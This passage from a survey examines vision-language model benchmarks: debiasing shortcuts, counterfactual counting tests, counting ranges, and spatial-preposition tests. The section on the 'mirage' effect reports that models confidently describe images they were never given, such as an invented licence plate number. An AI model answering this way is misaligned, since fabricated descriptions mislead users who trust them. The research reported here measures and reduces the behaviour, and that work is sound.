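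### Removing the predictable questions

The Stress-Test also gives each question a score, which is high if the text-only model could predict the answer. Iterative Bias Pruning removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, scores the rest again, and repeats until it reaches a set limit. Rescoring is necessary because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, if the first batch removes most of the questions whose answer is "2", then "3" may become the best guess.

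Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased with hand-written filters instead of this automatic procedure. One filter removed questions in which an object's size is close to the average for its kind, and others removed questions whose answer is often correct for other questions in the test. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video.

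The filters target questions that are easy to answer blind, so a lower blind score was expected. The gap between the two scores is more informative, and it grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. To check whether this was just because there were fewer questions, Brown and colleagues also removed 54% of the questions at random, in ten separate trials. The gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Automatic pruning within each question type, at the same removal rate, gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points, which is better than random removal but worse than the hand-written filters. On MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little to learn, pruning did no better than random removal.

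The published figures also show how the model did on the questions that the filters removed. The kept questions make up 46% of the test, so the blind score on the removed ones was

(44.7 − 0.46 × 32.0) / 0.54 ≈ 55.5%,

and the same calculation gives about 64.3% with the video. The video therefore added about 9 points on the removed questions, compared with 16.7 on the ones that stayed. The filters mostly took out questions on which the video mattered less, but they also discarded some that the model needed it for.

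The debiased version also has a different mix of questions. Debiasing removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, and Brown and colleagues advise against using the result as a direct replacement. They didn't rerun the Stress-Test on the remaining questions.

Developers now report results on the debiased version of VSI-Bench as evidence that their models don't rely on shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7% and 63.3% on VSI-Bench and 56.4% and 57.0% on the debiased version, and presents the 6.3-point drop as a sign of genuine spatial understanding. A small drop is weak evidence without a blind score, which is the model's score without the video. Cambrian-S, another model trained for spatial questions, dropped by only 7.8 points with the video, from 66.1% to 58.3%, yet it scored 46.9% on the original test without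 the video.

*ReVSI* uses newly written questions, which take more work. It brings back objects that appear once, adds questions about the combined count of two kinds of object, and leaves out things of nearly fixed size, such as beds and toilets. It also reports that many of the original answers were wrong or couldn't be checked, a problem that no text-only test can detect. The 3D scans sometimes missed objects that are plainly visible in the video, and models that receive only 16 to 64 frames may never see the object they are asked about. On the new questions, commercial models did as well as before or better, while open models lost up to 40%, most of all on counting, relative distance and direction.

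### Answerable from text, answered from the image

The Stress-Test shows that a model could answer a question without the video, but not that any particular model did. Suppose a room has two lamps. One model answers "2" because that is the usual answer, and another because it finds both lamps. Both get the same score, and the Stress-Test would flag the question either way. A low score on the Stress-Test doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because, like any blind baseline, it can't detect shortcuts in the picture.

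To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change its visual input. *ReVSI* deleted every frame that showed the object to be counted, which made the correct answer zero. For questions about size, it replaced all the frames with black ones. Several models, including InternVL3.5, still did surprisingly well in these tests, so their answers must have come from something other than the video. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) similarly tests yes/no questions about spatial relations by keeping the question fixed and checking whether the original image supports the model's answer more than comparable images that lack the relevant evidence.

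### MIRAGE: describing images that nobody supplied

A model asked about a picture it hasn't been given should say that the picture is missing. *Mirage* (2026), by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, shows that leading models often answer as if they could see the picture, which the paper calls the mirage effect. The researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, and sent the questions without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time.

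Some of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and said a crowd had 98 people. When asked to identify an object in the sky, three models named Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

The rate probably overstates how often people encounter mirages. GPT-5, one of the tested models, judged the answers. It counted an answer as a mirage if the answer neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, even if it described nothing. Asadi and colleagues also tested the models through APIs, and saw mirages less often in the ordinary chat products.

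They then measured how well models do on existing benchmarks in this state, using a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, and each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy on average without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

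| Benchmark | Subject | Everyday scenes? |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Radiology images | No |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert-level medical questions | No |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | No |
| MMMU-Pro | College-level questions with figures | No |
| Video-MMMU | Academic videos | No |
| Video-MME | General videos, including daily life and sport | In part |

These results provide little evidence about photographs of kitchens and streets, because medical questions often describe the patient at length, which gives a language model more information than "How many dogs are there?"

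The mirage score also doesn't correct for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without the images and 76.0% with them, a mirage score of 63%. The questions have four options, and the usual correction for guessing lowers those results to 31% and 68%, which brings the mirage score down to 45%. On VQA-RAD, which has only yes/no questions, a model that got 70% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

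A further experiment avoids this problem by comparing two blind scores. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they sent the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing. They infer that a model responding as if an image were present draws on hints that it doesn't use when told to guess. Whatever the explanation, a blind test may make a benchmark look sounder than it is if the prompt says that the image is missing.

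Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. Much of that loss could be luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one of them would be right on

1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58%

of the questions, so B-Clean would remove more than half of a test that gave nothing away. It also favours questions whose wording misleads the models. On what remained of MicroVQA, which has five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the results are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

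### Why training permits it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to training, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer. A model that ignores the images but makes the best use of the text receives a larger penalty than the best possible model. The difference equals the information that the image adds once the question is known, so it is tiny when the question nearly determines the answer. For example, 98% of the VQA questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes", so even perfect use of the photograph adds only 0.14 bits of information per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns how to respond to them.

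Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. In the last three cases, the correct response was to decline. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, which the models hadn't trained on, it fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right images stayed within a point of where it was before. However, the trained models sometimes decline even when the image is valid, at rates of 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

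### Looking for mirages in a model's internal activity

A model may also ignore an image that is there, and its answer will look the same as one based on the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect this from activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage" if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. They dropped the unclear cases.

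They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a mirage-like response and another didn't, so that a probe couldn't just learn which topics produce mirages. Trained on such pairs from all the benchmarks, a probe on the main stream of activations was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for the larger Qwen3-32B-VL, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 64.9% and 52.2% of the time, so the activations contain some information that the words don't, though not much.

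Another probe, which used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, was much more accurate, at 91.8% and 77.4%. But the labels depend on how similar the model's responses are with and without the image, and similar responses will tend to come with similar activations. Some of this accuracy therefore comes from how the labels are defined.

The labels have the same weakness as the Stress-Test, because a model that answers "2" both with and without the image may still have counted when it had the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) raises a related doubt about probes in general. It cites an intervention on a model's spatial information that still helped when a blank grey image replaced the original.

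Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions reveal little. Nearly all the mirage-like responses there were to questions that a person would need the image to answer, compared with only about half on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. But when they trained separate probes on the questions that do and don't seem to need an image, accuracy stayed around 60%, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis. It is also untested on everyday photographs, since all three benchmarks are medical or academic.

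## CounterCount: counting what is seen or what is expected

Before a model can count the dogs in a photograph, it has to find them, decide whether a toy dog belongs to the category, and work out whether the tail behind the car belongs to another animal. It can also skip these steps and guess a common small number, which is the habit that VALSE's three counting sets were built to expose. In their survey *Object Counting Across Modalities*, Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) point out that one street scene has several correct counts, depending on whether the question is about vehicles, parked cars or moving cars, and that a model can give the right number without having detected the right objects.

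Two older tests dealt with parts of this problem. *TallyQA* (2018) uses photographs from COCO and Visual Genome and separates simple counting questions from complex ones, which add a condition, as in "How many men are wearing glasses?" Crowd workers wrote 19,500 new complex questions. The developers tried to avoid questions whose condition doesn't change the answer, such as asking about glasses when every man in the picture wears them. But according to *PaliGemma* (2024), a report on a small VLM, TallyQA's answers are mostly 0, 1 or 2, and its labels contain many uncorrected errors.

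CountBench, introduced in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), fixes both faults. It has 540 images, 60 for each number from two to ten, and people checked that the caption, the count and the picture agree. The images come from LAION-400M, a public training collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so a model may have been trained on a CountBench picture together with the caption that gives its count. The selection is also unusual, since few captions state a count. *CountCLIP* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original work, found that at least 30 of the images had disappeared from the web.

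### Changing one count in a picture

A model's prior is the answer it would give without the image, such as four for the number of legs on a dog. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, counting the legs and relying on the prior give the same answer. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with counterfactual images, which are edited to contradict what is usually true.

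For each pair in CounterCount, an image generator made a realistic picture of a familiar subject, then a copy that differs in only one count. One copy shows a rabbit with four ears, and another shows a car with six wheels. People checked every pair and regenerated the faulty ones. The final set has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, including animals, buildings, flags and logos. Most counts are small so that difficulty with counting itself should cause few errors.

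The main test is multiple choice. Each question has four options: the count in the edited image, the usual count and two others. If the subject usually has two ears but has four in the edited image, the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 14 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They did not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship model, and they turned reasoning off in all but one experiment. The results therefore mainly describe small and mid-range models answering without reasoning first.

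The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. Ranking the models by their scores on ordinary images would therefore not give their correct order on the edited ones.

The human scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per image, so they show that most people see the right count. An individual may make mistakes more often than once in forty images.

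### What the wrong answers have in common

Alzahrani and colleagues sorted the answers to the edited images into three groups: 49.5% were correct, 39.1% gave the usual count, and 11.4% gave some other number. The usual count therefore made up

39.1 / (39.1 + 11.4) = 77%

of the errors. A model that couldn't count and picked a wrong option at random would choose the usual count a third of the time.

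Some of those answers may be ordinary miscounts. The two other wrong options together drew 11.4% of the answers, or 5.7% each. If miscounts land on the usual count just as often, they explain 5.7 of the 39.1 points, and the prior explains the other 33.4, about two thirds of all errors. This may overstate the prior's share, because when an edit removes one leg from a dog, the usual count is only one away from the true count, and a careless counter would often give that answer.

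Another result makes poor counting an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. When the models completed a sentence instead of choosing an option, 46.8% of their answers were correct and 39.3% gave the usual count. The usual count therefore made up 74% of the errors even when it wasn't listed as an option.

The second result is that accuracy on the edited images fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as expected if larger numbers are harder to count. On the ordinary images, accuracy varied between 76% and 100% with no downward trend. If the models had been counting there too, larger numbers should have caused more errors, so they were probably recalling the number instead.

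The strength of the expectation also seems to matter. The number of legs on a spider varies much less than the number of chimneys on a cottage. Models got only 20% of the edited pictures of bugs right and gave the usual count for 73% of them. For housing, they got 82% right and gave the usual count for 9%.

Models also missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count in 64% to 67% of cases when the edit removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when it added one. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that an absence is easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that parts of real animals are often hidden. When a side view of a dog shows three legs, the fourth is usually behind one of the others, so "four" would often have been the correct count for the photographs a model was trained on.

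### Four attempts to make the models look

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of weakening the prior. The table gives the average change on edited images, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Correct answers | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images have been altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason first | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
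| Increase attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The blurring experiment tests whether recognising the subject triggers the usual answer. The parts to be counted stay sharp, while the rest of the subject, such as a rabbit's body, is blurred. Accuracy rose, so recognition is probably part of the cause, though a model can still recognise a rabbit by its long ears. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", changed almost nothing, so the picture alone is enough to prompt the expected number.

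The models averaged just 53.8% even when warned that counts might be unrealistic and that they should count only what they saw. Reasoning helped about as little as the warning, although the researchers tried it on only four open models, with one run each.

Attention weights, computed by units called attention heads, set how much each patch of the image contributes to the answer. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the relevant patches 35.2% more attention than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers doubled or tripled the weight of the relevant patches, before rescaling, in a selected 5% to 10% of the model's attention heads. In some settings, they also hid the other patches from those heads.

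The intervention added no new visual information, so the gain suggests that the models already had some evidence they weren't using. But the reported gain for each model is the best of 12 settings tried on the same images, so some of it may be luck. For Gemma-4-31B the gain was 0.9 points, or five images. The method also requires someone to mark the odd part in advance, so it can help diagnose the problem but not fix it.

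None of the four changes recovered much more than a tenth of the 42 points the models lost. The experiments show that the prior's influence depends on the visual input and the prompt, but they do not explain most of the failure.

### VLMBias: stronger models, harder pictures

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 images in seven groups for an earlier benchmark, VLMBias. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, a group that included some of the strongest models of the time. The animal pictures show birds with three legs and mammals with five. Other images show a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe, a flag with a missing star or a chessboard with an extra row. The models correctly answered every question about a small set of unaltered images.

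| Group | Mean accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1 |
| Logos | 6.1 |
| Flags | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 |
| Game boards | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 |
| Average | 17.1 |

The illusion score covers both original and altered versions. Across all groups, 75.7% of the answers matched the expected one. The illusion questions raise the average score slightly, because they have yes/no answers and the models scored at chance on them. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

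These scores may be so much lower than CounterCount's partly because VLMBias makes subtler edits. It adds a single leg or stripe, or alters a car logo that may take up a tiny part of the picture, whereas CounterCount's giraffe with five heads is hard to miss. Some VLMBias items also involve large numbers, such as the lines on a Go board, where a model could fail because it counts badly. The answer format explains little of the gap, since CounterCount's models did nearly as well without answer options. The two benchmarks also tested different models, so the two averages can't show whether newer models have improved.

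The animal pictures give the clearest evidence, because there are few legs to count and they are fairly large. For these pictures, 94.1% of the answers gave the usual number of legs.

Vo and colleagues also examined where the information gets lost. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the visual encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small model, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. Given the same images, the full model was right 49.7% of the time and answered "four" for nearly all of them. The encoder's output therefore differs between the two kinds of picture, but the rest of the model does not use the difference. The classifier could have detected traces of editing instead of the extra leg, since only the images of five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing. A version of the test with plain rectangles drawn by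 a program reduces this concern, because the classifier was right 99.4% of the time and the full model 65.5%.

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, a much larger gain than from any of the changes in CounterCount. For photographs this meant isolating the relevant part, and for boards and flags it often meant changing the familiar design, so the models had less to recognise. Prompts telling the models to ignore prior knowledge or check their answer added less than three percentage points.

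Models trained to point at objects before counting them did better still on the animals. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, got 74.4% right. Molmo-72B, which pointed on only some of the questions, scored 48.9% overall and 90.1% when it did point. A model that finds each leg in turn relies less on the total it remembers.

Later models had mixed scores. Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, which averaged 30.7%, and Grok-4, which averaged 17.7%. Much of GPT-5's gain came from the chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, but it scored 4.8% on animal legs. Both models are from 2025, so these results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

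### When expectation is a sensible guide

A defender of these models could reply that trusting a prior is often right. Dogs with five legs are extremely rare, and a blurred or crowded photograph can easily make a four-legged dog look as if it has five.

Suppose that one in 10,000 photographs of dogs shows a dog with five legs, and that a model misreads four legs as five in one of every 100 photographs. A million photographs would then include about 100 five-legged dogs and about 10,000 four-legged dogs misread as having five. A visual reading of "five" would be right only about 1% of the time, so "four" is the better answer. A model that answered "five" every time it got that reading would do worse on ordinary photographs.

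The argument holds only when the evidence is poor. If the model misread only one photograph in a million, then a million photographs would contain 100 real cases and one misread one, and a reading of "five" would be right 99% of the time. A good observer should follow the prior only when the view is unclear.

Vo and colleagues briefly showed the animal pictures to 78 participants. After 0.2 seconds, participants got half of the altered pictures right, and 34% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. After two seconds, they got 93.8% right and gave the usual number 5% of the time. The models got only 2.1% right with no time limit. Participants presumably had the same expectations as the models, but two seconds was usually enough for them to count correctly.

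The human comparison is not entirely fair. Half of the pictures in that study were altered, so participants could soon tell that something was odd. In CounterCount, people first had to pass a trial in which six of the ten images were edited. Both groups had good reason to stop trusting their expectations. But the written warning in CounterCount gave the models a similar reason, and they gained only four points from it.

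So the defence applies to a model that sees the picture too poorly to correct its expectations. It doesn't show that such a model can count, because the model's good score on ordinary pictures would come from the same expectations. The defence is also weaker when people are likely to ask about unusual cases. People seldom ask how many legs a dog has unless something about the dog prompted the question, and someone checking a shelf or a machine for a missing part is asking about the kind of case where models did worst.

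### Counting when there is no usual number

A tray of apples has no standard number, so prior knowledge of the subject helps little in counting them. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, CVPR 2026) contains 5,300 images of this kind, along with texts and audio clips. The images include everyday objects, crowds, fish, wheat and aerial views. The questions range from plain counting to counting only what meets a condition, such as people in red shirts.

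The 21 models gave exactly correct answers between 8.9% and 21.9% of the time. InternVL3.5-241B did best, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, got 16.8%. These scores are low, but the crowd pictures average 356 people each, and few humans would count that many exactly. Rong and colleagues don't give a human score for comparison. Allowing an error of up to 20% raised the best result to 57.1%.

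The breakdown by number of objects is more useful. GPT-5's answers were off by an average of 2.5 on images with up to ten objects, 11.0 on images with 11 to 100, and 312 on images with more than 100. A few very large errors must account for much of the 2.5 average, because the mean squared error on those images was about 210, and it would be near 6 if every answer were off by 2.5. Most models also tended to undercount.

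*Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) compares some newer general models with specialist counting programs. Gemini 3 Pro had an average error of 5.5 objects, GPT-5 had 7.8, and the specialist program GeCo had 10.8. But Gemini's occasional large errors were worse than GeCo's.

#### Objects behind a box

Hidden objects reverse the problem in CounterCount, since a model now has to use its expectations. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, took 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as rows of bottle caps, and covered part of each with a black box. The model had to assume that the pattern continued behind the box and give the total. For each image, the error is

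|true count − answer| / (true count + answer).

In one example, GPT-4o treated a tray of 20 bread rolls as a four-by-four grid and answered 16. The error is 4/36, or 11%, which is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum.

Four models from 2024 had an average error of 21.1% on the uncovered photographs and 27.4% on the covered ones. GPT-4o, the best of them, had errors of 13.3% and 14.8%. Most of the error was therefore present even when nothing was covered. On a sample of 100 covered photographs, three students had an error of 3.8%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-4o. The models did much better when they received the coordinates of the visible objects as text, which suggests that they had more trouble finding the objects in the picture than adding them up.

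CountGD, a specialist program that counts only visible objects, still beat all four models on the covered photographs it hadn't trained on. Ignoring the hidden objects caused less error than the models' miscounting of the visible ones.

#### How far the newest models can count

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a series of studies in which models struggled to count more than about four objects in a picture. The best models can now count higher. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in October 2026, with reasoning effort set to low where that setting was available. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for six of them. The last column gives the largest number of dots up to which a curve fitted to the model's accuracy stays at 80% or more.

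| Model | Dots, up to 60 | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects | Range on dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 92 | 51 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 89 | 52 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 74 | 24 | 20 |
| Grok 4.20 | 66 | 74 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 67 | 12 | 7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 59 | 14 | 6 |

Each column has only 50 to 100 images, so some of the ranges are very uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's range could be anywhere from 6 to 50. But the gap between the two Gemini models and the rest is too large to be noise.

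All nine models were almost perfect on up to four dots. On CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 got fewer than half of the edited images right, although most of the counts were small. The two studies used different settings, with reasoning off in one and low in the other. Still, a model that can count four dots can count high enough for four ears, so its failure on the rabbit is unlikely to come from an inability to count.

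Gemini 3.7 Flash made no mistakes on the 50 dot pictures, which had up to 60 dots each, but got only about half of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects right. Dots are identical and easy to tell from the background, while real objects overlap and may be cut off at the edge of the frame. The model's errors on photographs probably come from missing objects or misjudging which ones to count, though some of the stored answers may also be debatable. There is no human score for these photographs.

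Jia and colleagues also let the models place a numbered tag on each object they counted. This seldom improved accuracy, but it helped the researchers check whether the answer came from the right objects. Across the dot pictures and the more crowded photographs, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 14.5% of objects without a correctly placed tag, and its answer matched its number of tags in 90% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 78% of objects, often because it put tags in the wrong place, and its answer matched its number of tags only about half the time. It still gave the right total for 62% of the dot pictures, so it must often have reached its answer without counting its tags.

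## What'sUp: left, right, on and under

A model may have learned from text that mugs usually stand on tables, and so choose "on" without using the image. Patterns of this kind let the text-only GPT-1 pick the right preposition in 77% of VALSE's spatial items. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) wanted to remove this advantage in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*. They needed pictures of mugs under tables as well as on them, but an image search for such arrangements found no accurate ones, so they took their own.

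### Four photographs of the same two objects

The What'sUp benchmark has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. Each set shows the same two objects from a fixed camera, and only their arrangement changes. In subset A, which makes up about half of the sets, one object is on, under, or to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. In subset B, one household object is in front of, behind, or to the left or right of another on a black tabletop.

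For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Each caption is true of exactly one photograph in the set. A model that always chose "on", because mugs usually stand on tables, would therefore get one photograph in four right, the same as random guessing.

Kamath and colleagues report three scores:

- individual accuracy: the share of photographs for which the model picks the right caption (chance is 1/4, or 25%)
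- pair accuracy: the share of opposite pairs, such as "on" and "under", for which it gets both photographs right (chance is 1/16, or 6.3%)
- set accuracy: the share of sets in which it gets all four right (chance is 1/256, or 0.4%).

A model that sticks to one preposition scores 25% on the first measure and 0% on the other two.

The table gives results in percent for three of the 18 models they tested in 2023.

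| Model | Subset A, individual | Subset A, pairs | Subset B, individual | Subset B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.3 | 0.5 | 31.6 | 1.0 |
| XVLM 16M | 50.7 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 10.8 |
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8 | 44.2 | 37.7 | 21.1 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Language researchers who tried a sample of 100 items got them all right. BLIP-VQA, which came close to human scores on VQA v2, had the best overall individual accuracy, at 47.8%. No model got every item right in more than 2.9% of the sets in either subset. CLIP's pair scores are far below chance, as happens when a model gives the same preposition for most photographs. Kamath and colleagues saw some models do this.

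### From near chance to near-perfect

Generative models soon did much better. Li and colleagues compared CLIP with models built on its unchanged encoder. They split each What'sUp set into two opposite pairs and offered only two captions per photograph, so chance for a pair is 25%. The table gives pair accuracy in percent.

| Model | Left/right (A) | On/under (A) | Left/right (B) | In front/behind (B) |
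|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 1.9 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.2 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 96.1 | 64.1 | 100 | 47.1 |

The generative models did best on left and right, the relations on which CLIP did worst in subset A. "In front of" and "behind" may be harder because a photograph shows left and right directly, while depth has to be inferred.

By 2026 even that gap had mostly closed. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, report that Qwen3.6-27B scored 99.4% on subset A, with all four captions to choose from, and 100% on a two-choice version of subset B. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did equally well. (No whole number of right answers out of subset A's 408 items gives 99.4%, so the researchers probably left out some answers that they couldn't classify.)

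What'sUp can no longer distinguish between good generative models, and a near-perfect score reflects performance on only a narrow range of cases. All the captions have the same form, the captions for a set always name the same object first, and "left" always means the viewer's left. A model could rely on any of these regularities and still get a perfect score.

### The same scene, asked about in other words

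Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) varied the wording in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, using TableTest, a benchmark of computer-made pictures of objects side by side on a table. With 64 objects, there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to place one to the left of another. Each of the three models tested could name at least 96% of the objects when they were shown one at a time, so failure to recognise an object explains few of the errors.

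They asked about each scene in eight ways. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: the blender is to the right of the cupcake | 86 | 95 | 50 |
| Pick a correct statement out of four | 86 | 84 | 16 |
| Pick a statement that does not hold out of four | 44 | 43 | 38 |
| Is the blender to the left of or to the right of the cupcake? | 98 | 85 | 51 |
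| The same question, with "inside of" as a third option | 97 | 90 | 31 |
| The ... is to the left of the ... | 26 | 39 | 36 |
| The ... is on the left side of the table | 88 | 89 | 47 |
| The blender is to the ... of the cupcake | 74 | 84 | 52 |

Chance is 50% for the first four prompts, because two of the four statements are always true and two are false. A researcher using only the fourth prompt would have concluded that Llama 3.2 has mastered left and right, and one using only the third that it does worse than guessing.

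These prompts set different tasks, though. Picking a false statement involves negation, and filling in two blanks requires the model to name both objects in the right order. As a control, Khemlani and colleagues replaced each picture with two sentences describing which object was on which side of the table. Llama 3.2 then scored 85% on picking a false statement and 96% on filling in both blanks. So it could handle both formats when the layout was given in text, but not when it had to read the layout from a picture.

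The cleanest evidence comes from changes within a single prompt. When object A was to the left of object B, the three models averaged 89% accuracy on "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" but 66% when the question listed "to the right of" first. Llama 3.2 was near-perfect on every version, so the drop came from the other two models. When InstructBLIP had to fill in the direction, it was correct 92% of the time if the answer was "left" and 12% if it was "right". A model that almost always wrote "left" would produce those figures, but its 52% average would look like ordinary guessing.

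Rewording the captions can also raise a model's score. Kamath and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on pairs of captions such as "a mug behind a plate" and "a plate behind a mug", and the models picked the right one 52% of the time. With captions of the form "a plate with a mug in the background", they were right 67% of the time. In one large set of training captions, "background" appears about four times as often as all the study's spatial prepositions combined.

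The three models in TableTest date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 11 billion parameters, so the figures don't describe current models. But the problem the figures illustrate applies to any benchmark with one fixed prompt, including What'sUp.

### Who is to the left of whom

To answer "Is the mug to the left or right of the plate?", a model has to find both objects and keep track of which one the question is about. Here the mug is the target, the object to be located, and the plate is the reference. Matching each object to its role is called role binding. A model that finds both objects but swaps their roles will give the opposite of the right answer.

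Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, test this with two changes, each of which reverses the correct answer. A role reversal changes the question to "Is the plate to the left or right of the mug?" but keeps the same photograph. In a location swap, the two objects trade places and the question stays the same. What'sUp suits the location swap because its sets already contain both arrangements. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the change. The table gives What'sUp results in percent for four of the ten models.

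| Model | Single questions | Both right, roles reversed | Both right, locations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 84.5 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.9 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 |

Song and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on single questions can hide inconsistency. However, part of the drop comes from requiring two correct answers. If Qwen3-VL-8B made its mistakes at random, it would get both questions right 0.943² = 88.9% of the time, which is almost exactly its actual score.

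The kind of mistake tells more than the size of the drop. The two questions in a role reversal have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one of them right has given the same answer twice. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of such pairs is

2 × (94.3 − 89.2) ≈ 10%,

and it got both questions wrong in only about 0.5% of pairs. A model that saw the mug on the wrong side of the plate, and otherwise reasoned correctly, would get both wrong. Misreading the layout therefore explains very few of Qwen's errors. In nearly all of them, it put the mug to the left of the plate and the plate to the left of the mug, or both to the right. It may have lost track of the roles, or it may have favoured one answer word when it was unsure.

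An experiment on the models' internal activations suggests that confusing the roles causes at least some of their errors. Song and colleagues used simple drawings of coloured shapes to measure how the activations for an object's name differ depending on whether the object is the target or the reference. They then strengthened this difference while the models answered questions about What'sUp photographs. Without retraining, the share of role reversals with both answers right rose from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral and from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA-1.6. These gains are small, but strengthening the difference would not have helped models that already kept the roles firmly apart.

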